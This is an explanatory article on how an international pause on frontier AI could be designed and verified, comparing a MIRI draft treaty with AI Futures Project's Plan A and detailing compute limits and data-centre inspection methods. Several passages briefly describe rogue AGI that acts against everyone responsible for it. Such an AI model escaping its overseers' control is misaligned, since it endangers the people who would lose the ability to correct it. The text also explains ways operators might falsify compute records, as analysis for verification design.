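# Keeping an international AI pause in force: mutual inspections and a coalition against rogue AGI and self-replicating weapons

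## What an international AI pause is and why it would need inspectors

An international AI pause is an agreement among states to stop making frontier AI more capable. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the day, which come from a small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese. People could keep using approved existing systems during a pause. Advocates want time for research on controlling more capable systems and for governments to prepare. Their main worry is superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at most intellectual work. Many would halt development earlier, before artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across most of that work.

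No such agreement exists. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents, but neither step includes verification or enforcement, as War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out. There are proposals for a coalition of states that would agree to the pause, inspect one another, and act together against anyone who breaks it or threatens them all.

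### Pauses, bans and slowdowns

A pause is meant to end, either on a date or when some condition holds. Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher who co-wrote one proposal, described the pause to Nautilus as a "temporary but durable stop" of perhaps ten years. In Plan A, a scenario that *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) analyses, the pause runs from 2035 to 2040. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, has a draft treaty that sets no end date. The treaty, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues present in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would keep the halt in place until development can proceed safely, potentially for decades.

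A permanent ban has no such exit condition. But a pause works as a ban if nobody can agree that its condition has been met. In a 2023 debate summarised in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, Matthew Barnett pointed to supposedly temporary moratoria that became permanent, including the halt to above-ground nuclear tests.

"Pacing" means slower progress. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and coordinating capability checkpoints. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the proposal the same day, according to *The Law of Stop* (2026). Models would keep improving under this proposal. A pause can also be a step towards pacing. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offers a mandatory temporary pause as a stopgap until the measures for resuming training are ready.

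A single company can also stop voluntarily, but it cannot stop its rivals. If they continue, *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues, the company may lose its lead and years of effort without making anyone safer. Investors add to the pressure; the same paper cites an estimate that Anthropic alone entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in eleven months. Countries face a similar problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. They also estimate that if the United States and China made a deal without global enforcement, the next developer would probably undermine it within a couple of years. These estimates are rough, but they explain why the proposals extend beyond two signatories.

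The best-known call for a pause came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people had signed by September, according to the institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). The letter called for the pause to be "public and verifiable", and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not act. It did not explain how anyone would verify the pause, a gap that Fortune (2023) noted at the time. Laboratories carried on without having to declare their computers, let outsiders inspect them or face a penalty.

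By that autumn the idea had few defenders, even among people who feared AI. Astral Codex Ten reported that the organisers of the debate could not find one participant to argue for a plain six-month pause. One objection was "compute overhang", meaning that chips would keep improving while training stood still, so progress would resume with a jump. Another was that the most careful developers would obey and lose ground to everyone else. The Future of Life Institute replied in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that six months is too short for others to catch up. That may be right for six months, but a ten-year pause would give a cheater plenty of time.

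### What there is to count

An AI model consists of hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers, called weights. During training, computers run data through the model, measure the error in its output, adjust the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeat this a vast number of times. Inference is running the finished model to answer a request, which doesn't change the weights. The typical pause proposal forbids large training runs but allows inference on existing models. *The Closing Window* (2026) outlines such a regime, with the chips gathered into monitored data centres.

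The usual measure of a training run is its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model of early 2025, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, according to figures used by Scher and colleagues. The common unit for hardware is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, which can perform roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. If it averaged half that rate, one chip would need about 250 years for a run the size of DeepSeek-R1's, and a thousand chips would need about three months. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so a thousand would cost about $31 million.

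Today's frontier training runs are far larger. William Fithian, a Berkeley statistician and Holliday's co-author, told Nautilus that OpenAI probably trained GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 flagship, on more than 100,000 chips at a single Texas site for four to six months.

The chips also have to sit close together, or at least have very fast links. Training proceeds in steps, each starting from the weights the last one produced. Within a step, thousands of chips work at once on different portions of the data or different parts of the model, and they must exchange and combine their results before any of them can begin the next step. A very large model also doesn't fit in one chip's memory, so developers spread it over many chips that pass intermediate results back and forth. Slow connections leave expensive hardware idle. A large run therefore needs a conspicuous concentration of specialised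 equipment, which would help inspectors find it.

Inference is easier to hide than training. Different computers can handle different requests, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that inference takes relatively few chips. A developer can also use inference to make a model more capable, by letting it reason for longer or by sampling many answers and keeping the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of a capability that would normally need 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of training but might need only 10<sup>24</sup> with heavier inference. Better algorithms also get more capability from the same chips, and research on training across distant sites could reduce the need to concentrate chips in one place. The regime in *The Closing Window* therefore restricts some research as well as large training runs. Limits on training come too late for a dangerous model that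 already exists, so governments would then have to control inference, as *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) observes.

### A cheating member, and threats without an owner

The coalition would face two kinds of danger. One is a member that signs the agreement but races in secret. Its covert project might aim at a breakout, a move into forbidden development in the hope of gaining a decisive lead over the others. Because this danger comes from an identifiable state, the other members can watch that state, bargain with it and threaten it.

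The second is a threat that no member controls. A rogue AGI would act against the wishes of everyone responsible for it, and no state or company could reliably stop it. *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses "rogue" more broadly, to include an AI that pursues harmful goals because a human wants it to. A self-replicating weapon, such as an engineered pathogen or self-spreading malware, copies itself after release, so even the people who released it may be unable to recall it. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon says he thinks AGI is unlikely to overturn nuclear deterrence between great powers. He worries more that it could enable small groups and individuals to obtain biological and chemical weapons.

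The two dangers can overlap, because a member's secret laboratory, working fast and without outside scrutiny, could plausibly produce a rogue AGI. This is partly why MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the proposed agreement to wartime alliances between rivals, such as the one between the Western Allies and the Soviet Union. MIRI concedes that the comparison is imperfect, since superintelligence is not an external enemy in the way a hostile state is, and critics may dispute that the threat is clear or that anyone could defeat it.

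### Why willing states might still race

Two powers may enter an AI race even if both think it would be dangerous. Their situation resembles the prisoner's dilemma from game theory, in which police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so both betray and end up worse off than if both had kept silent. Similarly, each power has a reason to run a secret AI project whatever its rival does. If the rival holds back, racing offers a decisive lead, and if the rival races, holding back means defeat. Both may therefore race, although both would prefer joint restraint.

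Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think this is the wrong game. They think states face a "trust dilemma", in which each prefers mutual restraint and races only because it expects the other to. They argue that the race isn't worth winning even if superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, which is the main assumption of those who want to race. The prospect of that advantage, they say, would give rivals cause to attack before the project was finished. A system able to overpower a great power's military would also endanger its own maker if control failed, and if control held, whoever commanded it would gain enormous power at home.

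In a trust dilemma, reassurance is enough, because a state that knows its rival is holding back has no wish to cheat. If states instead face a prisoner's dilemma, each is tempted to cheat even when it is certain the others are complying, so the other members must also detect cheating early and stop the cheater from benefiting. Which dilemma applies depends largely on whether a government believes it could control the AI it built. Katzke and Futerman make a good argument that it should doubt this, but leaders may not. Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection as Fearon, stresses that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about the technology, whether or not they are right.

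An international AI pause would need inspectors because each side has to be able to check on the other. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side has enough confidence that the other is constrained too. Inspectors can supply some of that confidence even if the governments are not friendly. They also help an honest state, which otherwise has no way to prove that it is keeping its word. *Who Can Say No?* cites a precedent from 1987, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. The methods for AI are less settled. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) write in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that the available mechanisms vary in maturity and need further research and testing.

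### Seven premises

The case for the coalition is a chain of claims, and some links bear more weight than others. A coalition that could do nothing about a loose pathogen might still hold its members to a pause. If members would not answer a violation, on the other hand, even excellent inspections would achieve little, since a cheater could accept being caught. The premises are these:

1. **Joint restraint is better for each power than a race.** Katzke and Futerman argue that it is. Sarah Kreps, in the collection that bears her name, suggests instead that a faster and more transparent race might be safer than a long period in which no state knows how far its rivals have got.

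2. **Negotiators can put the pause as limits that inspectors can check.** Chips and large training runs lend themselves to this. Research and heavy inference are harder to pin down.

3. **Members can check one another without giving up more than they gain.** Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in Kreps and colleagues, doubt it: civilian and military AI are so entangled that monitoring would reach into military and economic secrets. Katzke and Futerman answer that a superintelligence project would stand well apart from ordinary civilian AI.

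4. **Members would find a covert project in time.** "In time" means while they can still do something effective about it. Finding the project eventually is not enough.

5. **Members would answer what they find.** Evidence may be ambiguous, and a confrontation with a nuclear-armed state carries dangers of its own.

6. **The coalition can also handle threats that no member controls.** Inspections built to catch a cheating government may be of little use against a rogue AGI or a self-spreading weapon.

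7. **All this can last as long as the pause must.** Time works against the members here. *Agreements Have a Clock* points out that computing power keeps growing even while everyone complies, so a later cheater would need less time to pass the frozen frontier.

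## How the coalition would be built

The second premise, that negotiators can write a pause as limits inspectors can check, depends on the rules, which two groups have worked out in some detail. The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues wrote at MIRI in 2025 would ban large training runs until developers can build superintelligence safely. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year scenario that the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in July 2026, the United States and China stop briefly, resume while watching each other's work, and stop again several years later with much more capable AI. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

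In both designs, the coalition's members are states that have agreed to the pause, open their AI industries to inspection by the other members, and act together against anyone who breaks the pause or endangers them all. Companies are not members, and each answers to the state where it operates.

Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China does not accept it as a state that can sign treaties. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan follow the rules without signing, as it already does with nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities under an arrangement with Taiwan and the United States.

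### A council of two

Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would be the only initial members of an Executive Council. The Council would set policy, fund the coalition, appoint its chief official and approve inspections of suspected secret sites. Both countries would have to agree to each of these decisions. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work of tracking chips, checking their use, policing research and collecting information from national intelligence services. Either country could veto the Technical Body's decisions.

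AI can change faster than diplomats can meet, so the head of the technical body could immediately alter a training limit or the scope of the research ban if waiting would be dangerous. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

Other members would have little formal power. The Council could invite some of them to its discussions and could add members, but it could also amend the treaty for everyone without a wider vote. Scher and colleagues argue that the coalition can respond faster if fewer states must consent to a change, and that no agreement would work without the two states on the Council. They expect other strong states to bargain for a seat.

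Because decisions need consensus, either founder could block an inspection on its own territory. Scher and colleagues model these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection requested by one member goes ahead unless three quarters of the governing council votes against it. The MIRI draft partly compensates by letting each founder run its own verification effort, with access to everything the technical body learns. That would help raise suspicions, but often only a visit could settle them. A veto would look incriminating, although a government might also use one to protect an ordinary military secret.

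In 1946 the United States proposed a much more centralised arrangement for nuclear energy. Bernard Baruch, its delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, wanted an international authority to own or manage every dangerous stage of the work, beginning with uranium mining, and to license and inspect the rest. No state could have vetoed punishment for violations. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would have given them up once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned and destroyed first and refused to give up its veto, and the Baruch Plan was never adopted.

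The MIRI draft avoids both disputes. The two powers would declare their chips on the same schedule, and data centres could stay in private hands, so neither country would have to give its industry to a foreign body. Each would also keep its veto, and probably neither would sign without one. But Baruch opposed the veto because a violator could use it to protect itself, and the MIRI draft has the same problem.

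### Limits on training, chips and research

The draft counts any computation that adjusts a model's weights as training. It sets one limit for training a new model and a lower one for further training of a finished model (post-training or fine-tuning).

| Size of the training run | Rule | Time needed on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No report or approval | Up to a week |
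| From 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP to 10<sup>24</sup> for a new model, or to 10<sup>23</sup> for further training | Advance report, and approval by American and Chinese inspectors | From a week to two years, or to ten weeks |
| Above those ceilings | Ban, with possible exceptions for safe uses | More than two years, or more than ten weeks |

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They therefore propose limiting the number of operations used in training, which a developer can calculate in advance and inspectors can check against the chips available and the time they ran. The main limit is slightly below the scale of strong models from August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train. They set it low to leave a margin for better training methods. Arms treaties have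 also sometimes set limits below existing levels. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, made its signatories scrap dozens of large warships.

By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the main ceiling. They had published the weights of many of them, and nobody can take back weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The draft would therefore let people keep using these models and limit only how much further they train them.

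A second rule would require any group of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s to be kept in a declared site. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in the same building would exceed this limit. States would have 120 days to find these groups and report their locations, and would update the list every 90 days. Owners could keep their chips, but those with small clusters might have to move them to a larger data centre and use them remotely, much as cloud customers do now. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory, and the Council could cap annual production so that no member could stockpile chips for a quick breakout.

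The chip limit and the training ceilings work well together for new models. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed would need two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, so a small undeclared cluster is a poor tool for building a frontier model from scratch. The limits are less effective for existing models, because the same cluster, which its owner would not have to declare, would reach the ceiling for further training in about ten weeks. Scher and colleagues consider halving the permitted cluster, but that would only extend the time to twenty weeks and would make enforcement harder, since they already expect clusters below 100 chips to be quite difficult to find.

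Limits on computing would also become less effective if research continued. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP today would take about 10<sup>22</sup> in a little over four years, and a developer could train it without telling anyone. The draft therefore restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training across scattered sites, and on designing or making better AI chips. The technical body would decide which of this work may continue under supervision and which must stop. Members also could not fund, teach or publish the prohibited work.

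Governments have restricted ideas before. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even a private citizen. Courts still haven't settled whether that is compatible with the constitutional right to free speech, because in 1979 the government dropped the case that might have decided the question.

The research rule is the MIRI draft's weakest test of the second premise. Inspectors can check a training run against a numerical limit, but they would have to judge whether a new method brings superintelligence closer. Researchers could sincerely disagree about that, and governments could dispute it in bad faith. Scher and colleagues also accept that a few people with common hardware might work on a new approach unnoticed. MIRI published a separate paper on checking research limits in June 2026.

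The draft would let people keep using existing chatbots and let companies train small models freely. It also encourages research on specific applications, including drug discovery, climate modelling and self-driving cars, as long as the research doesn't make AI more capable in general. These permissions rest on a judgement from August 2025 that running existing models could not contribute much to building superintelligence. Models have improved since then. If the judgement no longer holds, inspectors would have to examine what approved models are doing, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder than checking whether anyone is training a new one.

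### From a declaration to a halt

Two rivals are unlikely to accept all this at once. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues describe one possible path in six stages, which they do not present as a recommendation.

In the first stage, the heads of state would issue a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals or elections. Both countries would also begin tracking chips and developing ways to verify limits. In the second stage, they would open secure channels between officials, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems, and announce large training runs in advance. In the third, they would negotiate the limits and test verification on each other. The treaty would not take effect until the fourth stage. The fifth stage would be for solving the safety problems and preparing society, and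 the sixth would be for building superintelligence.

The incident channel that the United States and China agreed to open in September 2026 would fit among the early steps. Arms control has often grown from such steps, and governments can take them without being convinced of the full case. But companies could keep improving their models throughout the first three stages. Scher and colleagues argue against waiting because chips spread, monitoring gets harder, and the halt has to come before someone trains a dangerous model. If the early stages took many years, the treaty might no longer work by the time the two powers trusted each other enough to sign it.

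### Plan A's two pauses

AI Futures Project calls Plan A a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without a deal. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, whose author helped with Plan A's text, the scenario assumes that the United States acts wisely, while other countries pursue their own interests and cheat when it benefits them.

The two governments reach their deal in 2029, and large-scale AI research stops for about six months. The governments put this pause together in a hurry, and *total research transparency would be nice* describes it as a crude stopgap. They then strengthen it by taking joint control of the supply of new chips, tracing the existing ones and moving nearly all of them into data centres that both sides audit. Companies resume training in the early 2030s under a ceiling on capability, which the two countries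 raise together.

*Agreements Have a Clock* has them pause again in 2035, this time at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. In between, they use these AIs to work on safety. Other countries follow the rules in return for access to the AI and a share of the wealth, but they have almost no voting power. The wealth would be considerable, since Rodriguez and Cox describe economic growth as still "roughly doubling every year" during the slowdown.

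Plan A therefore pauses AI development only for about six months in 2029 and again from 2035 to 2040, and paces it in between. AI Futures Project doesn't propose a continuous halt because it expects any such deal to collapse eventually and wants the world to make progress on safety first. One of the scenario's writers did say in an online discussion, though, that a long stop "might even be better than Plan A".

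The main safeguard is what the group calls total research transparency. Its *ai 2040 transparency plan* would divide data centres into inference centres, which would run only approved models, and research centres, where all training and experiments would take place with American and Chinese auditors and monitoring devices on site. Companies would still own the machines, but anyone could ask to see the companies' code and experiment records, and the answers would be public. The weights and some of the data would stay locked inside the centres.

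To keep thieves from copying the weights, the research centres would limit outgoing data to about one megabyte a second. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, could still be copied out in less than two weeks at that rate, so the protection would have to come mainly from the public log of everything that goes out.

The MIRI draft would forbid scientists to publish a much better training method, while Plan A would require companies to disclose one. AI Futures Project accepts that this openness would help a covert project. It estimates, very roughly, that 67 percent of new algorithms would leak under total transparency, compared with 14 percent if researchers lived and worked inside sealed sites. To limit how much a covert project could gain, it wants companies to develop fewer new algorithms.

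It still favors openness, on the grounds that bad regulation is a greater risk than covert projects. Today the people who know most about a frontier model work for the company that sells it. If outsiders could study the same evidence, they could catch mistakes that a few officials and auditors would miss. Companies would also have less reason to race for a better method if their competitors could copy it immediately. Scher and colleagues worry instead that a sufficiently efficient method would let someone build dangerous AI on hardware that nobody monitors. If that could realistically happen while the agreement is in force, publishing algorithms is a serious mistake.

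Plan A does less than the MIRI draft to show that negotiators can write the limits down. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the deal is only a transparency mechanism. In the scenario, a government that dislikes one of the other side's training practices threatens and bargains until both agree to ban it, and national regulators work out the details. A practice is banned if most nations, weighted by their bargaining power, consider it unsafe. Under such a system, inspectors could check that the records are complete, but they couldn't report a violation of a rule that the governments were still arguing about.

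This flexibility has some merit, since a list of dangerous methods drawn up in 2029 would probably be out of date by 2035. The MIRI draft also needs a technical body to keep revising its rules. But the second pause requires a defined threshold, so someone must decide when AI has reached the level of top human experts, in which fields and by which tests. Regulators would learn what a model can do only after a company had trained it, which is the same difficulty that led Scher and colleagues to count FLOP. Regulators could reduce the risk of overshooting the threshold, but not remove it, by allowing small increases and testing each new model before permitting the next.

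### A medical firm under each design

Suppose a firm wants to adapt a general-purpose model for hospitals. The model has 70 billion weights and was published before the agreement. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word).

If the firm trains the model on a billion tokens of clinical notes, the run takes about 4 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, far below the reporting threshold in the MIRI draft. The firm could do this overnight on 16 of its own H100s without telling anyone.

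With 100 billion tokens, the run grows to about 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, and the firm has to report it in advance. It would give the technical body its training code, an estimate of the computing required and supervised access to the data. An American and a Chinese inspector would have to be on site and approve the run in writing, and either could refuse. The inspectors would check that the firm used only methods from an approved list. They could read the data but not take it away. This gives patients some protection, but a hospital might still hesitate to show medical records to two foreign governments.

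With 300 billion tokens, the run passes 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and the ceiling for existing models, so the firm would need an exception. Scher and colleagues name medical technology as a field in which the technical body could grant one, and they would let the body presume approval for medium-sized medical runs. But their exceptions clause refers only to the ceiling for new models, so negotiators would have to settle whether a large fine-tuning run qualifies.

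The firm could work out most of this with a pocket calculator, which is an advantage. The burden might fall on the inspectors, because each run would need two of them on site and many companies and universities could do runs large enough to report. Sixteen chips are enough to pass the reporting threshold in a week.

Under Plan A, whether an AI project could continue would depend on the date. The 2029 stop would cover AI research that needs a lot of computing power. A small medical project might be allowed to continue, but regulators would need a threshold for what counts as small, perhaps one like MIRI's.

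After that, the firm would presumably have to train its model in a research centre, since fine-tuning produces new weights and inference centres run only approved models. Anyone could buy computing time there, and the firm would get the same terms as a frontier company. Its code would become public, but the patient records could stay in the closed database that *ai 2040 transparency plan* reserves for weights and sensitive data. Once regulators approved the finished model, it could move to an inference centre.

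Hospitals could then use the model with considerable privacy, because the plan places medicine in its lowest risk tier, where a model behind the frontier can run without keeping any record of the conversation. Research relevant to engineered pandemics falls in a higher tier and would be logged, so a vaccine developer might face closer scrutiny than a hospital. The firm would give up its trade secrets, though. If its main asset was a better way of training medical models, its competitors would have that method within days.

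### An alliance of rivals

Neither design alone explains why two rivals would accept so much intrusion. MIRI looks for an explanation in wartime alliances, from the Second World War and other conflicts. Athens and Sparta fought Persia together, Chinese Nationalists and Communists interrupted a civil war to fight Japan, and the United States and Iran fought on the same side against the Islamic State in Iraq. These partners cooperated without trusting each other or first settling their disputes, because each thought the common enemy was worse.

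MIRI prefers the comparison with the wartime Allies to the more familiar one with nuclear nonproliferation. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty accepted that a few states had the bomb and tried to keep it from the rest, whereas the MIRI draft would forbid superintelligence to everyone, including the superpowers. Nonproliferation also preserves an existing order, while wartime allies work towards a goal and plan for what comes after it. The Allies designed the postwar financial system at Bretton Woods during the war, and MIRI wants the coalition to use the pause to plan for what follows it.

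At the peak of the Second World War, the United States spent more than 40 percent of its national income on the war. MIRI expects a pause to cost far less, but uses the figure to show what states will pay when they feel threatened. It doubts that deterrence would be enough, because it thinks some powerful people will see superintelligence as a prize worth any risk. The coalition would therefore have to make superintelligence impossible to build.

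MIRI admits that critics could say the threat is neither clear nor external, and both objections are serious. The Allies in the Second World War faced a visible enemy outside their alliance. In an AI coalition, the two founding members are also the most likely to build the rogue AGI they are trying to prevent. An ally that deserted in 1942 would have left the others to fight without it, but a member that deserts this coalition may create the enemy itself. People who see superintelligence as a prize may also be running one of the member governments.

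MIRI replies that it isn't hard to picture a data centre full of genius-level AIs as a hostile foreign country. This comparison would be persuasive if such an AI had already escaped or attacked someone. Until then the threat is only forecast, and governments can interpret the same forecasts differently. In the political situation MIRI considers plausible, one of the two powers is fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone, while the other has only enough doubt to hesitate. The second government would be under much less pressure to stay in the pause when it became expensive. MIRI expects the danger to become clearer with time, and hopes this happens early enough to act.

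The alliance comparison helps explain why enemies might sign, but it is less useful for working out how to make them comply. Wartime allies could judge one another's effort by what happened at the front, whereas the United States and China would have to look inside each other's data centres. For ways to check compliance, Scher and colleagues borrow mostly from arms control treaties on missiles, chemical weapons and nuclear materials.

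## Inspecting declared data centres and laboratories

The third premise is that members can check one another without giving up more than they gain. Declared sites are the easiest place to test this, because the host has disclosed them and agreed to let inspectors in. Even there, inspectors have to find out what thousands of identical machines have been doing, and the host will want to protect its secrets.

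Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, explain in detail how this could work. Their study is a RAND working paper, so far without formal peer review, and draws partly on interviews with 18 specialists. The IAEA asks whether a country's nuclear declaration is correct and whether it is complete. Baker and colleagues adapt this to AI and arrive at four sub-goals:

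- 1A: The declared computing took place as described.
- 1B: It kept to the rules.
- 2A: The declared machines did no other large-scale work.
- 2B: The state has no large undeclared collection of chips.

A cheater has to defeat only one of these checks and will choose the weakest. If inspectors would detect 90% of false descriptions but only 20% of hidden sites, a careful cheater would hide a site and face a 20% chance of being caught. Visits to declared sites can help with the first three sub-goals but reveal little about hidden chips.

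### From the declaration to the final account

Suppose a company declares a site with 10,000 H100s. It reports that for the past 90 days the chips have run an approved chatbot and fine-tuned small models within permitted limits.

The first part of the declaration gives the owner, the location and the number of chips. This information is not very sensitive, and even the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. The second part covers the models, data and code, which are the company's most valuable property. These files could stay in the building while the inspectors took away only a cryptographic hash, a short number calculated from the files. If anyone altered the files later, their hash would no longer match the one the inspectors had.

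Next, the inspectors count the chips. Ten thousand H100s fill 1,250 ordinary eight-chip servers, which a small team could probably count in a few days. It could also compare the building with its plans to rule out hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear sites, and install cameras so that nobody can quietly remove chips afterwards. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think countries could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates live video tours, with an auditor directing the camera, as relatively established. But inspections are labour-intensive, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that they cannot monitor a site continuously.

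Inspectors would leave behind power meters to show when each server is working, network taps to record data passing between servers, and seals to show whether anyone has opened the equipment. A tap on a fast connection could fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds, so it would have to record a random sample. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between the cluster and the outside world instead.

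The host may suspect that these instruments contain spying equipment, and the inspectors may suspect that the host has tampered with them. Baker and colleagues suggest that the two sides agree on one simple, public design and that the host take apart a random sample of the instruments. The inspectors could read the instruments on site while the host's staff watch, so the instruments would not need an internet connection.

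The inspectors can now compare the declared work with what the chips did. This is difficult because chips may use anywhere from less than 1 percent to about 90 percent of their capacity for useful operations. The simplest approach is to assume that the company worked efficiently and calculate how many chip-hours its declared work should have taken. Inspectors could also estimate the number of operations from the power used, or run similar work on their own machines and compare the pattern of power use over time. All three methods have unsolved problems.

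Inspectors would also have to check that the company did the work it declared. Developers save copies of a model's weights at intervals during training. The inspectors would pick some of these intervals at random, start from the earlier copy, run the declared code on the declared data, and check that the result approximately matches the later copy. They would do this on a small cluster of computers that both sides had secured.

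If 5 percent of the intervals are false, 60 random checks have about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one. But a company might join the records of two training runs, leaving only one false interval. In a record of 1,000 intervals, 60 checks would have only a 6 percent chance of finding it. Inspectors therefore also need a quick test they can apply to every interval, such as looking for a sudden jump in the weights.

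A company could also write "training" code that only copies finished weights hidden in the data. To make this harder, inspectors could require random starting weights and a random order for the data. They could also check that the model fits its most recent training data best. Researchers have tested these defences only in a few experiments. Random ordering also doesn't work when a model generates its own training data as it learns, as in some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error).

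To check the chatbot, the inspectors would rerun a random sample of its answers. The results might not match exactly, because computers round off long decimals, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result slightly, and AI chips often vary the order to save time. Baker and colleagues think engineers can solve this with existing methods, such as using whole numbers. The company would also have to store its users' requests, which would add at most about 0.01 percent to the cost of answering them but could worry users.

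At the end, the inspectors compare the declared work with the chip-hours available. Over 90 days, 10,000 chips provide 21.6 million chip-hours. At half its peak speed, an H100 performs about 1.8 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations an hour. If the declared work came to 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, it would account for 19.4 million chip-hours, or 90 percent of the total.

The missing 10 percent might be idle time or measurement error, but it would also be enough for 3.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, almost four times the MIRI draft's ceiling for training a new model. If an honest company reached only 40 percent of peak speed when the inspectors assumed 50 percent, a fifth of its chip-hours would seem to be missing. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could help such a company become more efficient.

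Compute accounting is better suited to stopping the next frontier model than to enforcing a limit as low as MIRI's. Baker and colleagues want it to catch projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and they accept that smaller violations could fall within the margin of error. But a thousand H100s could reach MIRI's ceiling in about 23 days.

To limit training, Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links between groups. The chips could still answer text requests, but training across groups would become impractical. One group running at half speed would need about six months to reach MIRI's ceiling on computation for training a new model. It would reach the lower ceiling for further training of an existing model in 18 days, so inspectors would still have to watch what each group was doing.

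### Six layers of evidence

No single method is reliable enough for this inspection, so Baker and colleagues propose six layers, each with some way of addressing all four sub-goals.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep signed records of their work | A state may break or secretly alter them | Early versions exist, probably not secure enough |
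| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Needs research |
| Sensors and re-running | Meters estimate total use, and inspectors repeat some of the work | Measurement error and forged records | Needs research |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations privately | Staff may be loyal or afraid | Could start soon |
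| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Staff may lie well | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepts and hacking | Other members may be unable to check the evidence | Already in use |

The methods can complement each other. Re-running a piece of work can confirm that a company did it, but can't rule out other work. Power meters can reveal extra work without identifying it. A chip's own records could identify the work precisely, but only if the chip is trustworthy, so inspectors would also want external instruments.

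Potential whistleblowers make the technical checks harder to defeat. To falsify a chip's records, a government might need engineers to find a flaw, technicians to exploit it and officials to approve the plan, and any of them could reveal it. Baker and colleagues suggest sending relevant employees to the inspectors' office for visits of equal length, so that the host cannot tell who reported something. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google DeepMind named 1,254 to Gemini, but future projects may need fewer people as AI does more of the research, which would leave fewer potential whistleblowers.

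Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent", which may be too optimistic. A government that used a small, carefully chosen and closely watched team would weaken whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence all at once. The technical layers all depend on computers that at least one side has reason to distrust. The coalition might therefore have fewer than six separate chances of catching a violation by a determined government.

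Most of the technical layers will also take time to develop. Scher and Thiergart expected in 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed would need years of research. They thought a team could probably design and test one exception, a type of secure processor that attaches to existing chips, in less than two years. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that states cannot verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. This conclusion rests on pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can train large models across many small sites.

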